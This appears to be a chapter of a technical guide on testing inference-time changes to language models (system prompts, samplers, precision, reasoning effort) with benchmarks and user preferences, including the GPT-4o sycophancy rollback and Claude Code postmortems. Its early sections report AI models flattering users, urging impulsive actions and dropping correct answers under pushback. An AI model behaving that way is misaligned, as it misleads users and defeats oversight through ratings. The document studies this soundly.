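Users may also give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or endorses their views when it should correct them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that most people preferred a sycophantic style when they could choose, because it made them feel understood and not because they thought the advice was better.

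In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

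Before the launch, OpenAI's benchmarks and other offline tests generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their impression. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

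The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI published no figures from these A/B tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether ratings rose or just didn't fall. The small number of users was probably not the main problem, because if people liked the flattery, a larger test would have found stronger evidence that they liked it. And because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, good ratings afterwards were weak evidence that the training had improved anything else. A team that tries twenty system prompts and keeps the one with the best ratings runs the same risk without any training, since it may be choosing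 the prompt that flatters most.

### System prompts that change accuracy and satisfaction

A system prompt can have a large effect on sycophancy. OpenAI's first emergency measure that Sunday night was to edit the system prompt, and it credits the edit with reducing much of the harm before the old model returned. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured the effect of such edits by running GPT-5.4-mini with no special prompt and with each of three special prompts. The "objective" prompt told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. A mildly sycophantic prompt told it to be supportive and gentle in disagreement, and a strongly sycophantic one told it to agree even at the expense of the facts.

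They tested each version on MMLU-Pro and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. On TruthfulQA, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's first answer and argued for a different one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one of the versions and rated that version on five-point scales.

| System prompt | MMLU-Pro accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy after challenges | Satisfaction compared with the objective prompt (points) |
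|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.02% | 81.9% | |
| None | 54.33% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.62% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.55% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Suppose a company without a special prompt adopted the strongly sycophantic one. Its model would go from usually keeping to the right answer to almost always abandoning it, but its MMLU-Pro score would fall by less than a point. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in satisfaction between those two versions. With about 50 people per version, this does not show that satisfaction was equal, but the company could not have detected the damage from these satisfaction results. If the company instead adopted the objective prompt, its model would resist mistaken users much better, but the company would reject the prompt if it relied on a test based on satisfaction.

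The experiment does not show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants rated discussions of topics with no single correct answer, such as a four-day working week, while the accuracy figures came from other tasks. The prompts also changed both the model's tone and its readiness to agree, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects. Part of the dissatisfaction may reflect a useful effect of the discussions. People became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% when the model had no special prompt, and losing some confidence can be a reasonable response to a good counterargument.

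### Ratings and regret

Anthropic's data on real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, using another language model as a classifier. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with distorted beliefs, lead them to adopt the model's moral judgments as their own, or have them hand over important personal decisions.

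Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with the model's encouragement. It was well below average where users had acted on the model's words in a way that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret. In a separate sample, some users had sent messages drafted by the model to partners or relatives and soon regretted it.

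This is consistent with people rating harmful responses lower when they recognise the harm and higher when they don't. But the evidence is observational. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different response, and people who seek validation may give high ratings whatever they receive. The researchers did find the same pattern within each subject area, so it isn't only because people rate personal conversations more highly than technical ones.

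The study also gives a reason not to compare this month's ratings with last month's. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the rated data during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not say why. The raters may have changed, perhaps because fewer people click to complain as models make fewer basic mistakes, which leaves other kinds of conversation as a larger share of the ratings. A company that switched everyone to a candidate on the first of the month could easily mistake this drift for an effect of the switch. Running both configurations at the same time, with random assignment, avoids this problem.

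### What ratings do catch

OpenAI still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Users can see when an answer stops halfway, repeats itself, arrives in the wrong language or ignores the question, and a faulty sampler or cache can cause all of these. If such a fault spoils 2% of answers and half of those turn a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, the positive share falls by 1 percentage point. With the hypothetical 100,000 ratings per configuration, this drop is almost five standard errors, and the company would detect it more than 99% of the time. The fault may occur only with documents, languages or combinations of settings that nobody included in a benchmark.

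Ratings are also related to whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-up on a user's first day was associated with 5% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. They controlled for first-day usage, but enthusiastic people may still be more likely both to click thumbs-up and to return. Even if the link is causal, it only concerns whether people value the service, and the sycophancy studies show that people can value a service that misleads them.

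A company can reduce the noise by using more of what users write. *Reading Between the Lines* proposes measuring the sentiment of a programmer's next message, which is possible in about 67% of conversations, compared with the 2% that contain a rating. This could make visible failures much easier to detect, and it depends less on who chooses to leave a rating, but it does not help with errors the programmer has not noticed.

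Before relying on any of these signals, the company can run a null control by giving two random groups of users the current configuration. If it repeats this many times and the 95% intervals exclude zero much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small, probably because of repeat users. A positive control is harder to justify than on a benchmark because it would give real people a deliberately weakened model, but the company can use past accidents instead. If an earlier bug reached only some users, the company can check how far their ratings fell compared with everyone else's while the bug was live. If their ratings hardly changed, steady ratings during the next launch will not rule out another fault of that kind.

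## When should benchmarks be used, and when preferences?

Many problems with user ratings arise because users choose whether to rate. A company can avoid this by paying people, or using another language model, to judge every response in a fixed set. The judge either picks the better of two responses shown side by side, or scores a single response without knowing which configuration produced it. The company can plan and repeat these judgments like a benchmark, but they measure something different.

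### Correctness and approval

A benchmark question has a right answer fixed in advance, so a clumsy correct answer scores as well as an elegant one, and flattery doesn't raise the score. But this limits what benchmarks can cover. Nobody can write an answer key for a letter of condolence, and a benchmark of exam questions may fail to detect that a candidate has become rambling or rude.

A judge can compare two letters of condolence, but gives a single verdict that combines correctness, clarity, tone and length, and that verdict can change when only the style has changed. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) reports about 700 creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo. A model that always took its most probable token won 46.6% of them against the same model sampling at temperature 1. Its responses were 7% shorter on average, and a statistical correction for length raised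 its win rate to 49.9%. If the correction is right, length explains nearly all of the apparent loss.

### A non-inferiority test for a win rate

Suppose a judge compares the two configurations' responses to n prompts and may declare a tie. Let N, the net preference, be the share of prompts on which the candidate wins minus the share on which it loses. The test is the same as for accuracy, with N in place of D. If t is the share of ties, the standard error is

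√((1 − t − N²)/n).

This is the paired formula for benchmarks, with 1 − t in place of the discordance rate. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 50% + N/2, so a 4-point margin on N means ruling out a win rate of 48% or less.

In an invented example, the candidate wins on 340 of 1,000 prompts, loses on 360 and ties on 300. N, wins minus losses as a share of all prompts, is −2 points, and the win rate is 49% if ties count as half a win. The standard error of N is about 2.6 points, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is −6.4 points, or a win rate of 46.8%. This is below −4 points, so the candidate fails a test with a 4-point margin on N. If the candidate were truly as good as the current configuration, the test would need about 2,700 prompts to give it an 80% chance of passing.

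Forcing judges to choose makes the test less efficient. If they choose at random whenever they see no difference, the share of ties, t, falls to zero and the company needs about 3,900 prompts. Dropping ties afterwards changes what the margin means. A candidate that wins 4% of comparisons, loses 6% and ties the rest has a win rate of 49% if each tie counts as half a win, but only 40% if ties are dropped. The company should therefore decide how to treat ties when it sets the margin.

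Ties can also let a bad candidate pass. Suppose the true N is −6 points with 30% ties, and the company collects 5,000 judgments with a 4-point margin. With careful judges, this candidate would pass less than 0.1% of the time. If half the judgments come from people who click "tie" without reading, the measured loss and its standard error both shrink, the loss to 3 points, and the chance of passing rises to about a third. The company could identify these judges by including a few pairs that contain a deliberately damaged response.

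A win rate also doesn't measure how much worse a losing response is. A candidate that words its responses slightly worse can have the same win rate as one that gives dangerous advice on a few prompts. Rating each response on a scale keeps some of that information.

### Several judgments per prompt or per rater

Asking three people about each pair, like sampling several answers to a benchmark question, reduces the noise from the judges but not the noise from the choice of prompts. Suppose that in the example with 30% ties, where the variance is 0.70, disagreement between judges about the same pair contributes 0.40. Three judgments per pair then cut the number of prompts needed from about 2,700 to 1,700, but raise the number of judgments to about 5,000. As with repeated answers, the analyst should average each prompt's judgments before running the test.

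Judgments are also grouped by rater. If 54 people supply 50 judgments each and the intraclass correlation within a rater is only 0.02, the factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is 1.98, so the company needs nearly twice as many judgments as it would if they were independent. The correlation will probably be higher when the candidate has a distinctive tone, because some people will consistently like it and others won't. When the same people judge the same prompts, the analyst has to allow for both kinds of grouping, for instance by resampling whole prompts and whole raters.

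Repeating judgments adds little when the judge is a model. Kaplan had one model rate some responses twice and found that the judge's inconsistency made up only 8–12% of the variance in a paired comparison. Most of the rest came from the model under test, whose answers vary in quality each time. Using more prompts helps with that variation in a way that improving the judge does not.

### Kaplan's calibrated judge

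Kaplan's study of September 2026 is the most careful use of a model judge for inference-time changes so far. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated responses one at a time from 1 (unusable) to 7 (nothing a reader would object to). The main model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 220 prompts: 40 requests for explanations in English, 40 for explanations in Chinese, 60 for short Python functions, 40 arithmetic word problems and 40 hard problems. The hard problems were 27 in multi-step mathematics and 13 programming tasks, all with answers that a program could check.

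The unmodified model gave two reference answers to every prompt, and each method's score was its own rating minus the average rating of those two. In a pilot with only one reference answer, one that happened to rate well lowered every method's score on that prompt, and the methods' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.49. With two reference answers, the correlation fell to 0.12. Over all 220 prompts, the 95% intervals were typically about ±0.1 points for the milder methods, well below the margin of 0.3, but within a single domain they were often ±0.3 or wider.

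The table gives the change in rating for Qwen. The first run of the unmodified model solved 19 of the 27 mathematical problems.

| Method | All prompts | English prose | Python functions | Arithmetic | Chinese prose | Hard problems | Mathematics solved (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, second run against first | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.33 | 15 |
| Strict speculative decoding | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.14 | +0.16 | 18 |
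| 4-bit weights | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.16 | +0.24 | 18 |
| 3-bit weights | −0.70 | −0.46 | −0.84 | −0.09 | −0.91 | −1.11 | 12 |
| Early exit, cache recomputed every 16 tokens | −1.07 | −0.69 | −1.02 | −0.44 | −0.66 | −2.54 | 6 |

The two null controls and the 4-bit weights passed the equivalence test. The 3-bit weights and early exit, one of the positive controls, were clearly worse. The early exit results show that testing on a single domain can be badly misleading. A reader might find its English prose only a little rough, but its loss on the hard problems was more than three times as large as its loss on prose. It solved 6 problems, while the unmodified model solved 19 on its first try and 15 on its second. The drop from 19 to 6 therefore slightly overstates the damage, but luck of that size cannot explain a drop of 13.

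The choice of benchmark can mislead in the same way. On arithmetic, the 3-bit model lost only 0.09 points and matched the original's outcome on 39 of 40 problems, so a company that tested nothing harder would have approved it.

The domain results support equivalence within 0.3 points in only three of the five domains, although Kaplan concludes that 4-bit weights were indistinguishable from full precision in all of them at that resolution. On the hard problems, the 90% interval for the 4-bit model runs from about −0.06 to +0.53. Equivalence fails there only because the model might have improved by more than 0.3 points, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test. On Chinese prose, the lower end of the interval is about −0.38, so a loss of more than 0.3 points remains possible. More Chinese prompts would settle whether there is such a loss.

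The sizes of the losses also differ between models. On Llama-3.1 8B, the same 3-bit method lost 1.84 points overall and 3.11 on Python functions, while 4-bit weights again passed overall.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, recognised errors. On Qwen's hard problems, it gave an average of 6.07 to answers that the checking program accepted and 2.45 to those it rejected, and no rejected answer scored 6 or more. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the methods in the same order on samples of the responses. But Claude Sonnet 5 is far more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters. A company testing its best model may have no stronger judge, and a judge that cannot solve a problem may not notice that the answer is wrong.

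Measures that needed fewer resources did worse. The 3-bit model's next-token probabilities overlapped with the original's by 84% on English prose and 95% on arithmetic, but this overlap was a poor guide to harm within a response. In an earlier experiment, Kaplan replaced single tokens with plausible alternatives. Replacing a digit changed the judged outcome in 23% of cases, compared with 3% for punctuation marks, although the model's confidence was almost the same for both kinds of token.

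One remaining weakness is the margin. Kaplan chose 0.3 points partly because a pilot could detect a difference of that size, but that doesn't show that a loss of 0.3 is harmless. If one response in twenty fell from 7 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.3. The company should therefore also set a limit on the share of very low ratings.

The other weakness is that the null controls cannot reveal a judge's bias towards a style. Two runs of one model have the same style on average, so even a judge that strongly favoured long answers would find no difference between them. This matters little for 4-bit weights, which barely changed the length of Qwen's responses. For a system prompt that makes answers longer or warmer, the company needs another control, such as pairs of responses with the same content but different lengths.

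### The null control on Llama

Strict speculative decoding, the null control that was significantly worse on Llama, had its largest loss on the hard problems, where Kaplan measured a drop of 0.46 points (95% interval −0.81 to −0.11).

Chance could have produced this result. This control has ten such intervals, one for each combination of two models and five domains, and if they were independent, at least one would exclude zero about 40% of the time. But other evidence makes a software fault more likely than that figure suggests. The lenient version of speculative decoding, which runs through the same code, lost 0.44 points on the same problems. The 4-bit draft model lost only 0.01 points when it answered them alone, so neither a weak draft model nor a lucky pair of reference answers explains the gap. Responses to the hard problems were also about a third longer, and the loss remained after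 Kaplan excluded all unfinished responses.

Kaplan then used the unmodified model as its own draft model. The result was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.56 to +0.24, which is too wide to confirm or rule out rounding as the cause. Kaplan attributes the reading to this implementation on this model but does not explain it. The control still counts as equivalent over all 220 prompts, but a company should not launch on that basis, because an exact method that seems to lose half a point on hard problems needs debugging.

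### The dispute over min-p sampling

The min-p sampler removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. Suppose the five most probable tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 8% and only the first token survives, whereas top-p at 0.9 would keep three. When no token dominates, the threshold falls and min-p keeps more tokens. Nguyen and colleagues argued that min-p gives better and more varied text than other samplers, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the top-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025.

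Their benchmark evidence included these GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B:

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p clearly delays the collapse at high temperatures. But the same model scored 39.4% at temperature 0, so min-p's largest advantages come at settings no company would choose for arithmetic. On GPQA, min-p's score fell only from 29.2% to 24.6% as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 3, while top-p's fell below 1%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Min-p kept the model producing valid answers, but scores this close to guessing are little evidence of reasoning.

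Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people read stories by Llama 3 70B and score them from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. They reported that min-p consistently beat top-p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found that the original paper was missing the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. They ran twelve one-sided tests of min-p against plain sampling and top-p, at the settings meant to produce diverse text. Five were significant at the 5% level, and one remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The original claim came from a single test that pooled all the settings, including one where top-p was set to 0.1 and so produced three nearly identical stories.

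That refutes "consistently", but it does not show that the samplers are equal. All twelve differences favoured min-p, and if min-p had no real advantage, we would expect fewer than one of the twelve to be significant. The worst of the twelve lower bounds, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, is about −0.4 points, so min-p would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of half a point in every comparison.

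That pass is unreliable. Every participant read the same three stories for each setting, so the standard errors reflect variation between readers but not between stories. The readers were also poor at detecting damage. Nguyen and colleagues themselves later quoted a near-gibberish passage, generated by plain sampling at temperature 3, that participants had scored 7 or 8.

### Equal tuning, and the authors' reply

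Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K test on nine models, each before and after its final training, using about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. They tried 31 temperatures and up to six settings of each sampler, then compared the samplers' best scores for an equal number of attempts. According to Schaeffer's (2025) blog post, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. With the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

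Tuning one sampler more than another can make it look better when it isn't. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, recalls a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on min-p and found that he could make almost any sampler look like the best by tuning it more than the others. In the creative-writing comparisons, min-p was tested at about twice as many settings as top-p. Its best win rate was 56.5%, but Nguyen and colleagues also list a win rate of 52.9% for the same settings with a different random seed. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points. Both win rates are against plain sampling at temperature 1, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C may not prefer A to C, so a company should compare its candidate directly with its current configuration.

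Nguyen and colleagues replied mainly by revising their paper. They added the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and ran a second human study. They explained that the software in the first study had applied temperature after removing tokens, which weakens the effect of any sampler. The new study applied temperature first, as is usual, and gave readers complete stories, more reading time and an instruction to penalise incoherence. This time readers noticed damage, and scored plain sampling at temperature 3 close to 1 for quality. With each sampler's stricter settings, min-p scored 5.8 at that temperature and top-p scored 1.2.

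The second study supports min-p's advantage at high temperatures, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the earlier data weakly support it too. But the study gives little reason to use those temperatures. Min-p's best quality score was 7.57, at temperature 1, where plain sampling scored 7.43. The highest diversity score in the paper is 7.80, for min-p at temperature 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the published data, which is below min-p's score at temperature 1.

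Much of the dispute is about which comparison matters. Nguyen and colleagues hold the temperature fixed, because users pick one and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues let each sampler use its best temperature. Min-p can win the first comparison and tie the second. Benchmarks can show whether a sampler prevents collapse and whether it raises the best accuracy a model can reach on arithmetic. Finding out whether a higher temperature makes stories more interesting requires many readers and many stories.

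Neither side tested whether a company could switch from top-p to min-p without an unacceptable loss. A service running top-p at temperature 0.7 would need to rule out such a loss at that temperature, where Mistral's GSM8K score was 0.9 points lower with min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found little difference, but they set no margin for an acceptable difference, so their finding doesn't demonstrate equivalence.

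### When benchmarks and preferences disagree

A candidate's benchmark score may fall by more than the margin even though judges like it as much as before or better. The benchmark may be the better guide because its answers are right or wrong regardless of opinion, while people often miss errors or enjoy being agreed with. Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic prompt pleased users, but the model abandoned most of its correct answers under pressure. Preferences may be the better guide if the benchmark contains tasks that users never ask for, or if the grading program is rejecting correct answers in a new format.

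Reading the discordant answers will usually show which case applies. If the candidate's answers are wrong, the company should reject the candidate. If the grader scored them incorrectly, the company should fix the grader and regrade both configurations.

The opposite disagreement, in which benchmark scores hold steady but preferences fall, is harder to interpret. An explanation can be correct but too hard for the reader to follow, and scoring against an answer key won't detect that failure. But judges may also prefer longer answers just because they are used to them. Asking judges to rate correctness, clarity and tone separately helps distinguish these cases. A statistical correction for length can also help, but it is risky when the change was meant to shorten answers. If the candidate's answers are shorter because they leave out necessary steps, the correction may remove evidence of that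 harm along with the bias.

The safest rule is to set separate margins for benchmarks and preferences before testing and require the candidate to meet both. A rise in preference should not offset a loss of correctness beyond the margin, since the people who prefer the candidate's answers may be the ones receiving wrong answers. Where no right answer exists, as in fiction, preferences should decide, and a candidate whose stories people dislike should not pass because it scores well on mathematics. A harmless candidate is less likely to pass two tests than one, so each test needs about 90% power to keep its chance of passing both at 80%.

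### Matching the evidence to the change

Lower precision is not supposed to change the model's style, so benchmarks can provide most of the evidence if they include hard and varied tasks. System prompt edits are often meant to change style, so the company needs judges to assess whether the edit worked and benchmarks to detect other effects. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues describe the top-k, top-p and min-p samplers as extremely sensitive to temperature, so a result at one temperature may not hold at another. Reasoning effort trades accuracy against response time, and judges who see only finished answers cannot take the wait into account.

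| Change | Benchmark evidence | Preference evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Accuracy at the temperatures customers will get, with one answer and with the best of several | Blind comparison of long, open-ended writing, using many prompts and several responses to each so that judges can assess variety |
| System prompt | Correctness, coding and instruction-following, including whether the model keeps a right answer when challenged | Side-by-side choices, with separate questions on correctness, clarity and tone, and a check for length bias |
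| Precision (weights or cache) | Separate margins for multi-step mathematics, code, long documents and the main languages | Blind ratings of prose in each main language, with a limit on the share of very bad responses |
| Reasoning effort | Hard multi-step problems and long programming tasks, with time and tokens recorded for each | Comparisons in which people wait as long as they would in the product |

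## What can go wrong after a change has passed its tests?

A change can pass every test a company runs and still make the service worse. In September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts of how this happened to Claude. The two accounts cover three deliberate changes and three serving faults, none of which involved further training.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so before releasing it, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to shorten the output. The line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and limited text between tool calls (the model's requests to open a file or run a command) to 25 words. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the model on April 16, 2026.

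Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that had begun in March. Its engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

Anthropic gives no sample size or confidence interval for this drop, so outsiders cannot tell how likely it was to be chance. As an invented example, suppose the broader set had 20 evaluations of 500 tasks each, with a discordance rate of 10%. Even if the line were harmless, at least one evaluation would show a drop of 3 points or more about 29% of the time. If the two models' results were independent, at least one evaluation would show such a drop for both models only about 0.6% of the time. The agreement between the models is therefore better evidence of a real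 effect than the size of the drop, although their results are not fully independent because they attempt the same tasks.

The original tests probably missed the loss because they lacked the right kind of task, which a broader set included. Low statistical power could also explain the miss, since under the same assumptions one 500-task evaluation would detect a true 3-point loss only 68% of the time. Either way, Anthropic was right to withdraw the line without waiting for a precise estimate, because the evidence that it was harmless no longer held and removing it had little downside.

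The reduction in reasoning effort failed for a different reason. This time, Anthropic had measured a loss before making the change. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Internal tests of medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default on March 4. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. More test questions would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic had misjudged how large a loss its users would accept in return for speed.

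The third change contained a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster. From March 26, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. A benchmark that starts a new session for every task could not trigger the bug. Staff who tested external builds also missed it, because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. A test that resumed old sessions, with the clock moved forward, would have covered this case.

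The lower effort and the caching bug overlapped for twelve days and affected different users, so the complaints looked inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude more often edited code before researching it than it had previously. A before-and-after comparison like this cannot separate overlapping causes, but it suggests measures a company could track during a launch, such as how many files the model reads before its first edit.

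### Three faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the earlier faults. On August 5, 2025, the software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to the wrong servers, which were configured for a longer context. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected the same people repeatedly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

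A benchmark run on a correctly configured server would not detect this routing fault, and a small early deployment might not reveal it either. In a hypothetical deployment of 10,000 requests, about 80 would go to the wrong server. If users rate 1% of responses, the company would expect fewer than one rating from those 80.

A second fault sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some received code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic found the cause, a misconfiguration from August 25, and reversed it on September 2. It then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

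The third fault was in the sampler. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and it added a workaround. The cause turned out to be mismatched precision. The compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

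The workaround had been hiding another bug. The servers used approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly and is supposed to make mistakes only among improbable ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Suppose the three leading tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If the operation drops the first, the sampler can't choose it and instead picks between the other two with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

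The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation, which is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks and deployed changes to small "canary" groups before wider release. It concludes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that they missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred.

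The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. The criticism is fair for the sampler, because comparing approximate top-k with exact top-k takes much less work than grading answers. A simple unit test could still easily have passed, because the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors. To catch the bug, the test would have had to run on the TPUs, inside the compiled production software and at many batch sizes.

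OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that users noticed a decline in quality that did not immediately show up in staff use or the main product metrics. The investigation found several problems but no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and quality fell when the software summarised a long conversation several times. A sampling bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

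A bug that rare barely changes an average, but counting the symptom can reveal it. Suppose language switches normally occur in 0.01% of sessions. Among 10,000 sessions per configuration, the company would expect one switch under the current configuration and about 25 under the faulty one.

### Measuring what a test suite can detect

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably. A company can test its own suite by running deliberately degraded configurations through it. One such configuration can serve as a positive control, demonstrating assay sensitivity, meaning that the suite can detect a loss of that size. Running a series of configurations with different degrees of degradation shows how small a loss the suite can detect.

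Chauvin and colleagues used such a series, called TinyChange, to compare methods of detecting altered models. They removed anywhere from about a millionth of a model's weights to all of them, added noise of varying strength, or trained the model further for between 1 and 4,096 steps. For an inference-time change, the company would vary the fault it is worried about, for example by tightening a word limit in stages or by deleting the model's reasoning in 1%, 10% and then all of the test sessions.

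The following invented example uses a sampler that occasionally drops the most probable token. The test suite has 2,000 questions with 500-token answers, the undamaged model scores 80%, and the discordance rate is about 10%. One dropped token in ten ruins a correct answer, and the model recovers from the others. The last column assumes an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Frequency of dropped tokens | Answers with at least one | True loss (points) | Chance that the suite detects the loss |
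|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 3.9 | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.4 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 6% |

A harmless configuration would trigger this test 5% of the time, so the suite is almost useless against the rarest fault and little better against the middle one, which occurs once in 10,000 tokens. But if the answers were 5,000 tokens long, as they often are in programming tasks, the middle fault would also lower the score by about 3.9 points. Comparing the sampler directly with exact top-k is even more sensitive, since the middle fault would produce about 100 disagreements in a million tokens.

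To measure a real suite's detection rates, the company should repeat each comparison on fresh questions and count how often the suite flags the degraded configuration. It also needs a separate, larger measurement of how much harm each degradation does. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether an unflagged degradation was harmless or the suite missed a real loss.

Past incidents make good test cases because they contain damage that earlier tests missed. But engineers who keep adjusting a suite until it catches those incidents may learn little about whether it will catch new ones. To check this, a second team could create some of the degradations used to test the suite and keep them secret from the people who build it.

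### Testing the configuration that will ship

Anthropic found that the length limit hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. Testing each line separately can miss such a problem. The table shows two invented pairs of lines. Each pair reduces accuracy from 80% to 77%, but in a different way.

| Prompt | Lines that do harm only together | Lines that each do the same harm |
|---|---|---|
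| Neither line | 80% | 80% |
| Line A only | 80% | 77% |
| Line B only | 80% | 77% |
| Both lines | 77% | 77% |

With the first pair, a team could add each line to the old prompt separately, find no loss, and then ship both. Ablation fails on the second pair. If the team removes either line from the finished prompt, the score is still 77%, so both lines look harmless. Two differently worded requests for brevity might behave this way. A prompt with 20 lines has 190 pairs, too many to test thoroughly, but the team can always compare the complete new prompt with the complete current one. If that comparison shows a loss, ablation is useful for finding the cause.

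The company also has to repeat the comparison on every model that will receive the prompt. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested toxic-comment detection prompts on successive versions of GPT-3.5. Between the March and June 2023 versions, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the same instruction plus two examples. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

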